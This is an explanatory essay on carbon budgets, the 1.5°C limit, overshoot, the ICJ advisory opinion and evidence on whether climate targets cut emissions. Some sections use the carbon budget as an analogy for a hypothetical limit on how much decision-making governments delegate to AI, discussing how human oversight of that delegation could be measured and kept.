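Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC), an annual scientific update, estimates the remaining carbon budget at 130 billion tonnes of CO2, while the Global Carbon Project's estimate for the same date is 170 billion. Emitting the extra 40 billion tonnes would cause less than 0.02°C of warming, but the difference shifts the date when the budget runs out by almost a year. As warming approaches the limit, the budget becomes a small difference between much larger numbers, so tiny revisions to those numbers change it a lot.

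Revisions can cancel out a year's emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) reports that IGCC's estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes for a second year, although people emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025. Scientists had found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected. Revisions can also shrink the budget. Six years of emissions at about 42 billion tonnes a year would have reduced the IPCC's estimate of 500 billion tonnes to roughly 250 billion by January 2026, well above either of the later estimates for that date.

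Changes of method have had larger effects. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC derived budgets from climate models that started in pre-industrial times, so errors in the models' past emissions carried over into the remaining budget. Scientists now start from the level of human-caused warming in recent years. This change alone raised the central estimate by 350–450 billion tonnes. A better treatment of the uncertainty in warming per tonne then lowered it by about 100 billion tonnes. Scientists also revise the records of past emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Project raised its figures for past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year in its latest edition, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought.

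Researchers also have to define warming. Some use air temperature everywhere, while others combine air temperature over land with water temperature at sea. Rogelj and colleagues report that this choice can change estimated warming by about 10% and the carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes. The Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that set the 1.5°C goal, doesn't specify how to measure temperature or which pre-industrial period to use as the baseline.

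Carbon budgets also differ by the chosen probability of staying within the temperature limit. For January 2020, the IPCC gave 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C, 400 billion for 67% and 300 billion for 83%. According to Climate Change Tracker, the budget for an 83% chance had fallen to 30 billion tonnes by 2026, about eight months of emissions.

These percentages reflect only uncertainty about warming per tonne. The IPCC reports the other uncertainties separately because it could not formally combine them all. Uncertainty about warming to date could raise or lower the 2020 budget by 550 billion tonnes, which is more than the budget itself. The IPCC saw a small probability that the true remaining budget was already zero. An "83%" budget is safer than a "50%" one, but its overall chance of keeping warming below the limit may not be 83%.

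### Dividing the budget and stretching it

A tonne of CO2 has the same effect wherever people emit it, so scientists can calculate one budget for the world. For the same reason, the formula gives no basis for dividing that budget among countries, and governments have never agreed on how to divide it.

One rule would divide the budget in proportion to current emissions. China produces 32% of fossil CO2 emissions, so it would receive 48 of the 150 billion tonnes, about four years' worth at its present rate. Equal shares per person, which WBGU proposed in 2009, would give China about 26 billion tonnes, or two years' worth. India has slightly more people and much lower emissions, so it would receive far more under equal shares than under the first rule.

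Some people would also count past emissions. The world emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, and adding the 500 billion that remained in 2020 makes a total of 2,890 billion. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an equal share per person would give it about 116 billion tonnes. It has emitted several times as much, so its remaining share would be negative.

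Basing shares on current emissions makes some allowance for the fact that no country can replace its power stations in two years, but it rewards countries for having polluted. Equal shares are easier to defend in principle. Counting past emissions is fairer still to countries that industrialised late, although most early emitters did not know they were doing harm. So little of the budget is left that the choice of rule now matters less for how long large economies can keep emitting than for who should pay to cut emissions and later remove CO2.

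Oliver Geden, the adviser who doubted that the 2°C limit guides action, has also criticised carbon budgets as too easy for governments to stretch. Those that exceed a budget need not admit failure, because they can promise to remove the excess CO2 from the air later. They could also enlarge the budget without any new science by accepting a lower chance of staying within the temperature limit. In January 2020, accepting a 33% chance of staying within 1.5°C instead of 83% would have raised the budget from 300 to 650 billion tonnes.

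Rogelj and colleagues acknowledge that the wide range of estimates had reduced enthusiasm for budgets as a guide to policy. They think researchers could avoid the confusion by reporting each term of the formula separately, so that others can see why two estimates differ. That would settle many scientific disagreements and expose a government that quietly changed the probability, but Geden seems right that it wouldn't prevent the change.

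His criticism is weaker against the conclusion that people must stop adding CO2 to the air altogether. Any finite budget implies this, whether it is 130 billion tonnes or 1,000 billion, and the IPCC chapter finds that none of the uncertainties changes it. The budget therefore supports a zero-emissions target, which Höhne prefers to a temperature limit, better than it supports any particular year for reaching that target.

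### A budget for delegation to AI

The gradual loss of human influence would also build up from many small steps, so governments might be able to set a budget for the decisions that people hand over to AI.

Some researchers already apply budgets to individual AI systems. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses the term "delegation budget" for a set of limits on one session of an AI agent, including limits on irreversible effects and computing cost. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes that software firms ration an agent's autonomy on each task according to money, risk and the human attention it takes. None of these budgets limits the total that a society delegates. The society-wide budget below is a hypothetical constructed as a test, not an existing proposal.

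By analogy with the carbon formula, it would be:

$$\text{decisions left} = \frac{\text{acceptable loss} - \text{loss to date} - \text{loss from other causes} - \text{loss still to come}}{\text{loss per decision}}$$

Every loss in the formula is a loss of human influence. "Other causes" might include a growing concentration of wealth, and "loss still to come" might include experienced staff who retire after delegation has stopped. Nobody has a figure for any of these terms, though research might eventually supply some. The formula only makes sense if the loss per decision is roughly constant. The equivalent condition holds for CO2 because emissions have a common unit, their effects add up and persist, and their timing makes little difference.

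#### A common unit

Decisions are harder to add up than tonnes of CO2 because they vary enormously in importance. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) offers a partial solution. It multiplies a measure of how much each person, institution or AI system decides by the fraction of those decisions that can take effect without outsiders being able to reverse them in substance. If an AI system made 500,000 benefit decisions a year and officials could in practice overturn 95% of them, only 25,000 would count.

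This weighting usefully separates advice from control, but the fraction is hard to observe. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people can keep nominal authority over decisions without meaningfully controlling the outcome, and that reviewers who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit. The official fraction could therefore be 95% when the real one is close to zero.

Computing power is much easier to measure than the influence people have given up to AI. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) suggests personal and institutional "compute budgets" to limit AI's energy use. But the same amount of computing can be used to design a protein or to rule on thousands of asylum claims, so it is a poor measure of that influence.

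#### Adding up

Suppose ten officials review an AI system's decisions, and each can properly check 50 cases a day. The system refers one case in ten to them. The officials can check every referral if the system decides up to 5,000 cases a day. At 10,000 cases a day, they receive 1,000 referrals and have time for only half. The loss of human control per delegated decision is therefore not constant, since it is small for the first 5,000 cases and large for the next 5,000.

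The effect of a tonne of CO2 on the air also depends on how much is already there. Models and observations show that these differences happen to cancel, which is why the carbon budget works. The effects of delegation could also cancel if, for example, officials became better at supervising AI with practice. There is no evidence yet that they do, and no particular reason to expect it.

#### Persistence

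In a hypothetical case, a tax office and a pensions office each hand 500,000 decisions a year to AI for ten years. The tax office keeps 200 experienced caseworkers, who decide a sample of cases by hand to check the AI's work. The pensions office dismisses all its caseworkers. A new government then tells both offices to return the decisions to people.

The tax office can start on its most urgent cases within weeks, and its caseworkers can train new recruits. The pensions office has nobody who can do the work or teach it, so its recruits would have to learn from old files and from the AI they are supposed to replace. A delegation budget would record 5 million decisions for each office. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, people had equally little influence in both offices, but the prospect of restoring it was far better at the tax office.

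Methane breaks down within decades, so the warming it causes depends mostly on how much people emit each year, whereas the warming from CO2 depends on the total emitted over time. The carbon formula therefore has a separate term for other gases. Delegation at the tax office is like methane, because most of the loss disappears when the office stops delegating, while delegation at the pensions office is more like CO2.

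The lasting harm therefore comes from the loss of skilled people. A government could count those losses instead, but training can restore skills. A minimum number of trained staff, like the minimum for public services suggested by the planetary boundaries, would be a better limit than a total that only rises.

#### Timing

The same total of AI decisions can have different effects, depending on how fast it accumulates and which cases it includes. One million decisions could cover all of an office's 500,000 annual cases for two years, or a tenth of them for twenty. In the first case, the office might dismiss its caseworkers in the first year. In the second, they would still decide 90% of cases and stay in practice. But if the AI always handled the same tenth, such as disputes over foreign pensions, few people would remember how to decide those cases after twenty years.

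A budget for society's total delegation to AI therefore fails on persistence and timing, lacks a good unit, and assumes that delegations add up, which nobody has shown. Even a workable budget would raise again the dispute over how to divide it. A country with very few doctors would have a strong case for delegating more diagnoses than a country with plenty, just as poorer countries claim a larger share of the remaining CO2.

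#### Counting only what cannot be undone

A narrower budget avoids some of these problems. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, scores every action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (completely irreversible). The agent keeps a running total of these scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, it must stop and ask a human for permission to continue.

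Persistence is much less of a problem here, because the budget weights actions by how long their consequences last. Adding up the scores is still questionable. Ten actions that each score 0.1 use as much of the budget as one that scores 1, although ten small, mostly repairable mistakes may not be comparable to one missile launch.

A government could adapt the idea by counting only the steps in delegating work to AI that are hardest to reverse, such as closing the last course that trains people for a profession or dismissing the last team able to run a service by hand. After a set number of these steps, ministers would need parliament's approval for any more. These steps are rare and visible enough to count, and nobody would have to estimate how much influence people lose with each one.

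The budget could still be raised. Under the military proposal, the commander who sets it can also authorise more. This may be sensible during a mission, but a parliament that depended on AI could keep raising the limit.

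## The 1.5°C limit and what happens when it is passed

In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world will pass 1.5°C of warming whatever governments now do. It kept the limit as a temperature to return to by 2100.

### How 1.5°C entered the treaty

Low-lying island countries never accepted that 2°C was safe, because the resulting sea-level rise could leave some of them uninhabitable. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, their negotiating bloc, the Alliance of Small Island States, campaigned for 1.5°C under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". When governments accepted 2°C at Cancún a year later, they also agreed to a review that would consider tightening the limit to 1.5°C.

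During the review, which ran from 2013 to 2015, negotiators questioned more than 70 experts directly. In their final report, the experts rejected the idea that warming is safe up to 2°C. They instead called 2°C a "defence line" that governments should defend strictly while aiming for less warming. They admitted that the science on 1.5°C was less robust, but advised pushing the line as low as possible.

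In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments committed to holding warming "well below 2°C" and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands got their 1.5°C limit into the treaty, but with the weaker wording that the large emitters wanted. Each country sets its own emission pledge, so the agreement doesn't assign any country a share of the emission cuts.

Governments also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, which means that they adopted the number before they had commissioned the main study of it. The IPCC published the report in 2018. It compared the two levels of warming:

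| Impact | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one a century | At least one a decade |
| Insect species that lose over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| People who face severe heatwaves at least every five years | 14% | 37% |
| Sea-level rise by 2100 | 26–77 cm | About 10 cm more |

*Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the 1.5°C goal won general acceptance after scientists found dramatic impacts at 2°C but not at 1.5°C. That overstates the contrast, since most reefs die at either temperature. The IPCC made a strong case that the half-degree matters. But comparing two temperatures cannot show that either is a threshold, and 1°C would presumably also have looked better than 1.5°C.

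### Why one hot year is not a breach

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, put 2024 at about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels, the first calendar year above 1.5°C. The Paris limit applies to long-term warming, so this did not breach it. Natural swings can move a single year's temperature by a tenth of a degree or more, and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, had raised temperatures before and during 2024. Scientists therefore average temperatures over about 20 years, and Borenstein puts current warming at 1.4°C on that measure.

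Averaging over 20 years gives a more reliable but later answer on whether the limit has been passed. Suppose the world warms by 0.25°C per decade, which is close to the recent rate. The average of the past 20 years matches the warming of about ten years ago, so when it reached 1.5°C, actual warming would already be about 1.75°C. Scientists can shorten the delay by combining recent measurements with forecasts, but without an agreed method, two careful groups could give dates for the breach that are years apart.

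Forecasts leave little doubt that the limit will be passed. In May 2026 the WMO gave a 75% chance that average warming for 2026–2030 would exceed 1.5°C, according to the Climate Centre, a Red Cross organisation. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that staying within the carbon budget would require CO2 emissions to fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. In an explainer on its 2025 report, UNEP still called staying below 1.5°C technically possible. A year later it no longer did, although the long-term average had not yet reached the limit.

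### The court opinion of 2025

In 2019 law students from Pacific islands began a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The court delivered a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025. Such opinions do not bind governments, but other courts take them seriously.

The judges called 1.5°C the "agreed primary temperature goal" of the Paris Agreement, though they acknowledged that the treaty's text presents it as an additional effort beyond the 2°C goal. Under the law of treaties, the parties can settle how to read a text through later agreements, and the judges relied on two. At Glasgow in 2021 governments resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, and in 2023 they encouraged one another to set emission targets in line with it. The judges also described the Paris temperature goals as a concrete version of the aim in Article 2 of the 1992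 treaty, which did not define "dangerous".

The judges held that the temperature goal applies to all parties as a whole, so a government does not break the law simply because the world passes 1.5°C. Instead, courts use the goal to interpret each government's own duties, such as preparing emission pledges and making its best efforts to fulfil them.

Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, expects the finding on 1.5°C to be the opinion's most influential contribution to climate law, but considers the reasoning weak. The decisions the judges cited also reaffirmed the full range from "well below 2°C" to 1.5°C. Governments may have agreed only to take the lower number more seriously. When they met at Belém four months after the opinion, they reaffirmed the original text and did not mention the opinion. Rajamani suggests that the full range is a fallback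 for governments that fear the political consequences of passing 1.5°C.

One of the judges, Dire Tladi, offered a different justification. He argued that because the Paris Agreement rests on the best available science, treating 2°C as the main target would now undermine the agreement's purpose. Rajamani seems right about what governments agreed. Tladi's argument does not depend on that, but it uses science to settle a question that the IPCC had always described as a value judgement.

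The finding has already affected court rulings. In January 2026 a court in The Hague cited the opinion when it held that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully towards people on the Caribbean island of Bonaire, because its climate policy was not a fair contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. A Brazilian court used the same standard in a case about coal-fired power, but an appeal court overturned that decision.

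### UNEP's new measure of the gap

Every year UNEP calculates the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions governments have pledged for a future year and the emissions a temperature goal allows. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the summary of the October 2026 edition, in which UNEP calls passing 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable".

Earlier editions measured the gap against paths with "no or limited" overshoot, meaning that warming would exceed 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C before falling back. UNEP now considers those paths impossible. It replaced them with the lowest overshoot it still thinks feasible:

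| | Earlier benchmark | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Peak warming | About 1.6°C | 1.7–1.8°C |
| Average annual emissions cut | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Gap in 2035, in billion tonnes | 25 | 16 |

The figures are in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, which counts other gases by their warming effect. They are calculated as if governments will carry out all their pledges, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid.

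On the new path, global emissions fall by 18% from 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% by 2035. The latest pledges would cut them by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. CO2 emissions reach net zero around 2050, when the temperature peaks. The path also requires people to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century.

Even if governments follow the path perfectly, it has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming within 1.7–1.8°C, but only about a 50% chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100.

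The gap shrank by more than a third, but not because governments promised to cut more. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report and helped develop the formula for carbon budgets, stressed that the smaller gap is not progress and that the benchmark has worsened. The change was also less sudden than it looked, because a scenario in the 2025 edition already allowed an overshoot of about 0.3°C and a return by 2100, according to PIK's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections*.

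### Every tenth of a degree

The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told Borenstein that 1.5°C is not "some magical climate cliff", and that every tenth of a degree avoided still reduces damage. UNEP takes the same position, as did the judges in The Hague. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the judges also noted that even 1.5°C is not considered safe for most countries and ecosystems.

This view fits the evidence on heat, crops and sea level, where harm grows without an obvious break. Kopp and colleagues worry that people may give up if they think a threshold has been passed, but this view gives people a reason to keep cutting emissions after warming exceeds 1.5°C.

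The principle that every increment of warming matters is much less useful for deciding how far to cut emissions, because it implies that no level of warming is acceptable or counts as a final failure. A government can also point out that its own contribution is small, since a whole year of the world's CO2 emissions adds only about 0.02°C.

### The case against relying on a return

Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, argued that a world that passes 1.5°C and comes back will differ from one that never passed it. They expect seas to rise about 80 cm by 2300 without any overshoot, and about 40 cm more for each century spent above 1.5°C. Cooling afterwards would not lower the seas soon enough to help coastal towns, and extinct species would not return. Simulations with two climate models also showed that rainfall and temperature around the North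 Atlantic could differ for centuries, because ocean currents recover slowly.

A return to 1.5°C after passing it is uncertain. Schleussner and colleagues took an emissions path whose best estimate of peak warming was close to 1.5°C and ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model. The best estimate required no net removal of CO2. But in the middle half of the results, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 required removing between zero and 400 billion tonnes. In some of the worse cases, warming continued after emissions reached net zero, and just stopping it required removing up to 200 billion tonnes.

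Methods other than planting trees removed about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year when they wrote. At that rate, removing UNEP's 320 billion tonnes would take 160,000 years. Trees remove far more, but UNEP estimated in September 2026 that planting them could lower global temperature by at most a tenth of a degree. The industry may grow quickly, as solar power did, but unlike solar power it doesn't produce something people want to buy. Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford, told Borenstein that overshoot was absolutely the best hope but absolutely not likely to work.

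A promised return below 1.5°C is also of little use to people planning for the harm. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that eventual cooling would affect today's decisions only if planners looked at least 50 years ahead, and the EU's adaptation strategy covers about 30 years. A city building a sea wall or redesigning its hospitals for heat has to prepare for peak warming.

They still see value in cooling after the peak. A slow decline of 0.03–0.04°C per decade would avoid about 40 cm of sea-level rise by 2300, compared with staying at the peak. They want governments to keep the peak as low as possible and to build up the capacity to remove carbon dioxide as insurance, in case the climate is more sensitive than expected. Removing several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide might be just possible without serious damage to land and food supplies. UNEP's path would use much of that capacity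 even if the climate behaved as expected, leaving little as insurance.

### Did the limit survive?

On the day UNEP published its report, the UN information office UNRIC called the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable" in the headline of *Climate* (2026). Yet Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, said that the world could still attain the goals of the Paris Agreement (Shah, 2026, *Five Facts You Need To Know*). The headline treats the limit as a ceiling that warming should never break, while Olhoff's remark makes sense only if it is a level the world can return to.

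Schleussner and colleagues make a respectable legal argument for Olhoff's reading. They point out that the Paris Agreement does not require temperatures to stabilise, so bringing warming back below 1.5°C is part of meeting its long-term aim. UNEP's earlier report on overshoot, published in September, kept 1.5°C as the "central benchmark for climate ambition", according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’: UN* (2026). Keeping the limit also leaves governments with a target that requires them to cool the planet after passing it, which they would not have if they had accepted 1.8°C as the new limit.

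The emissions gap supports the opposite reading, because UNEP now compares pledges with the lowest overshoot still possible, and that level rises whenever governments delay. UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 0.1°C to the peak. After ten such years, the lowest possible peak would be roughly 1.9–2.0°C, and unchanged pledges might look closer to the benchmark than before. UNEP guarded against this in 2026 by showing the old gap of 25 billion tonnes beside the new one, but it is not obliged to keep doing so.

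The evidence suggests that 1.5°C is still the level to return to, but no longer the upper limit on warming. How much that matters depends on what the limit was meant to protect. A fairly quick return could still save much of the ice sheets, which melt slowly, but the harm to coral reefs depends on peak warming. The Paris Agreement's "well below 2°C" now has to serve as the upper limit. IIASA's *UN report urges immediate action on overshoot* gives a practical reason to defend it, since carbon removal can credibly bring warming back below 1.5°C only if the peak stays well below 2°C.

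Some critics think that talk of returning to 1.5°C makes it too easy to accept missing the limit. Climate Analytics complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that the September report hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. The criticism is reasonable, because a promise to cool the planet after 2050 requires almost nothing of today's governments. But UNEP could not keep measuring pledges against a path that was no longer possible, and the new path requires faster cuts than the old one.

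### A return path for human influence

A government that exceeded a limit on delegation to AI might also promise to return below it. The credibility of that promise would depend on whether people still had the skills and authority to take back the delegated work.

Suppose a country decides that AI may settle at most half of its contested building permits. The share then climbs to 90%, and the government promises to bring it back to half within 15 years. It would need 1,000 experienced planners to do so.

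If each experienced planner can train two others over five years, the number of planners triples every five years, ignoring retirements. A country that kept 200 planners would have 600 after five years and 1,800 after ten. A country that kept only 20 would have 540 after 15 years and would break its promise. A country that kept none could not start without foreign help.

Here AI governance is in a better position than climate policy. Nearly all of the carbon removal industry still has to be built, while the planners already exist and the country only has to keep enough of them. But they would need a steady supply of real cases to stay in practice.

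**Institutions.** The planners would need files that people can read and a tribunal that can hear appeals without AI. The government would also need somebody who wanted the return to happen. After 15 years, builders would be used to same-day decisions, and most voters would experience the return as slower service. As with overshoot, some effects would last, because the buildings the AI had approved would still be standing. If the loss of influence also showed hysteresis, cutting AI's share back to half would not restore the influence people had when its share first reached half.

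A law that ends the AI's authority unless parliament renews it is stronger than a promise to take decisions back, because the government has to win a vote to continue, whereas a promise leaves the burden on those who want to stop. Contracts with AI suppliers would also have to let the government leave and take its records with it. Unlike cooling the planet, a country could do all this alone, though it might lose business to neighbours with faster permits.

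The Dutch case depended on judges being able to understand the evidence and rule against their own government, and climate change had not affected that ability. If AI prepared the evidence and drafted the judgments, a court might no longer be able to enforce a limit on AI independently. A plan that tolerates overshoot in building permits would therefore have to keep the courts within their own limit throughout.

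## Whether climate targets changed emissions

In 2025 UNEP credited the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). For a global climate target to deserve that credit, three things have to be true:

1. The target led governments to pledge larger cuts than they would have pledged anyway.
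2. The pledges led them to adopt policies that they would not have adopted anyway.
3. The policies reduced emissions.

Researchers have good evidence that some policies reduced emissions. They disagree about whether the Kyoto Protocol's national targets did, and nobody has found a way to measure the effect of a global limit such as 2°C.

### Slower growth and its possible causes

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. At the earlier rate, they would have reached about 64 billion tonnes by 2025, more than 5 billion tonnes above the actual figure. The Global Carbon Project reports that growth in CO2 emissions alone slowed even more, from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% in the past decade.

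Projected warming has fallen too. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections for this century were 3–3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) gives UNEP's latest figures as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments also carry out their pledges.

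These projections show little sign of recent progress. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) already projected warming of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3–2.5°C if countries met their pledges. The projection with pledges was 0.3°C lower than the year before, but 0.1°C of that improvement came from a change in method, and UNEP expected the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C.

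The longer slowdown began at about the time of the Paris Agreement, but that is weak evidence that the agreement caused it. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, reproduced by Desdemona Despair (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts. Projected warming may therefore have fallen partly because forecasters in 2015 were too pessimistic about technology. A power company that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest option would build it without any climate target. Slower economic growth also reduces emissions, whatever governments have pledged.

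Some recent changes in emissions clearly have causes other than climate targets. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the conflict in Iran reduced oil use. In 2025 fossil emissions rose, but total emissions stayed roughly level because emissions from land use fell by about half a billion tonnes. That fall was partly due to less wildfire activity.

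Cheap solar power is only partly a rival explanation, however, because climate policy helped make it cheap. Germany and other countries subsidised solar panels while they were still expensive, and mass production then brought the price down. Some of those governments wanted to protect the climate, while others wanted a new industry or less imported fuel, so a temperature limit can't be credited with all of the fall in price.

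Global totals also combine very different national trends. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Nearly all of them had accepted the same temperature goal, so the goal alone can't explain why some cut emissions and others did not.

### The dispute over Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol is easier to evaluate because it set binding targets for only some countries. Under the 1997 treaty, 37 industrialised countries and the EU agreed to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, and developing countries had no targets.

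By 2009 the countries with targets had reduced their CO2 emissions by about 7%, but a substantial part of the reduction came from the economic crisis. A country can meet its target without doing anything in response to it. To measure the treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it.

*Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2015) estimates that countries with emissions targets emitted about 7% less than they would have without them, mainly because they emitted less per unit of GDP. The study used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. It matched countries that had targets with countries that had none but were similar in economic, population and emissions growth, then compared how emissions changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Earlier studies had put the effect at 8% and 11%.

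Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argued that effects of this size are spurious. Difference-in-differences assumes that emissions in countries with and without targets would have followed parallel paths without the treaty, but emissions in countries without targets were already growing much faster before 1997. Suppose emissions grow by 1% a year in a country with a target and by 3% in one without, both before and after the treaty. Over ten years, they rise by 10% in the country with a target and by 34% in the other. Someone who compared only these increases would attribute the gap to the treaty, although neither country's growth rate had changed. Pairing countries by emissions growth should reduce this error, but few countries without targets closely resembled the rich countries that had them.

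Almer and Winkler instead built a "synthetic" twin for each of 15 major Western countries. Each twin is an average of countries without targets, weighted to match the real country's emissions before the Kyoto Protocol as closely as possible. Any later gap between the two countries' emissions is an estimate of the treaty's effect. They also built twins from US states, which are rich and were never bound by the treaty.

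In an earlier version of their study, Almer and Winkler found that the Kyoto Protocol had no significant and lasting effect on emissions in any of the 15 countries they examined, whether they dated its effect from its adoption in 1997, each country's ratification or its entry into force in 2005. The same method did detect the effect of the Soviet Union's collapse on Poland's emissions, so it can pick up a large shock. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, is slightly more cautious, reporting "very little evidence" of a reduction by the major emitters.

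Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method but studied the ratifying countries as a group. Their emissions were about 7% below what she estimated they would have been without the protocol.

These results conflict less than they seem. A cold winter or a recession can change one country's emissions by several per cent, so a 7% effect is hard to detect in a single country. Averaging over many countries removes much of that noise, but the treaty's estimated effect may then also reflect anything else those countries had in common, such as EU energy policy. A modest reduction seems more likely than none, but the evidence for it is weaker than the repeated 7% figure suggests.

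Winkler views the treaty more favourably than his results might suggest. He said in Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?* that Kyoto showed the world could agree on climate goals and even fulfil them. His results and this view can both be right if governments mostly agreed to targets they were going to meet anyway. Oppenheimer and Petsonk's account makes this more plausible, since it describes negotiators setting the targets mainly by what seemed feasible.

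None of these methods can detect an effect that Kyoto had on every country, for example by making the public more aware of climate change. Almer and Winkler point out that measuring such an effect would require a twin Earth without the treaty. The same problem applies to any effect of the 2°C limit, because nearly every government accepted it, leaving no group for comparison.

### Laws and carbon prices

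The evidence is better for individual policies. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) studied climate laws in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. Each new law was associated with annual CO2 emissions per unit of GDP that were 0.78% lower during its first three years and 1.79% lower after that. Over the whole period, the laws cut emissions by an estimated 38 billion tonnes of CO2, roughly a year of global emissions. Acts of parliament had more effect than government decrees, and laws worked better in countries with a strong rule of law. Countries that pass many climate laws may differ from others in ways the statistics do not capture, so some of the reduction may have other causes.

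Stechemesser and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, looked for sudden drops in emissions in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022 that economic and other trends could not explain. They then checked which of about 1,500 policies had started around the same time. They found 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by 0.6–1.8 billion tonnes of CO2. Many combined several measures, such as a carbon price with subsidies or regulation. The other policies may also have reduced emissions, because a search for sudden drops will miss a law that works gradually.

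The EU's carbon market is one case where researchers can trace most of the path from a climate target to lower emissions. The EU started the market in 2005, partly to meet its Kyoto commitments. Companies in it need a permit for every tonne of CO2 they emit. *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimates that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8%, between 2008 and 2016, even though permits were cheap. That was almost half of the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto.

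The EU's experience suggests that a target can matter when it gives a particular government a number to meet and that government then puts a price on emissions. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a global temperature limit, which doesn't specify how much any government should cut.

### Games with a known and an unknown threshold

Researchers can compare small groups of people playing for money with and without a danger threshold, which they can't do with the whole world. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, divided them into groups of ten and gave them instructions that did not mention the climate.

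Players in groups of ten bought poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

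Without the €15 loss, a selfish player would buy nothing, because even a cheap chip costs 10 cents and returns only 5 to the buyer, although it earns the whole group 50. With the threshold, contributing can be better for a player than free riding. If the other nine players have each bought their fair share of 15 chips, the tenth can buy 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after everyone had paid. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of loss by only one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to its buyer. Including the usual 5 cents, an expensive chip was worth 20 cents to its buyer but cost €1. Buying all the cheap chips would bring the group only to 100, where the chance of loss was just starting to fall.

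When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, including all ten that did not know how large the loss would be, which could be anything from €10 to €20. When players did not know the threshold, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the best-placed group had a 20% chance.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how precisely players need to know the threshold. If it could lie anywhere in a range of $R$ chips, one more chip within the range is worth $15/R + 0.05$ euros to its buyer. An expensive chip is therefore worth buying only if

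$$\frac{15}{R} + 0.05 \geq 1, \quad \text{so} \quad R \leq 15.8$$

The theory predicts cooperation when the range is narrower than about 16 chips and free riding when it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg tested four ranges and a known threshold, with ten groups for each:

| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
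|---|---|---|---|
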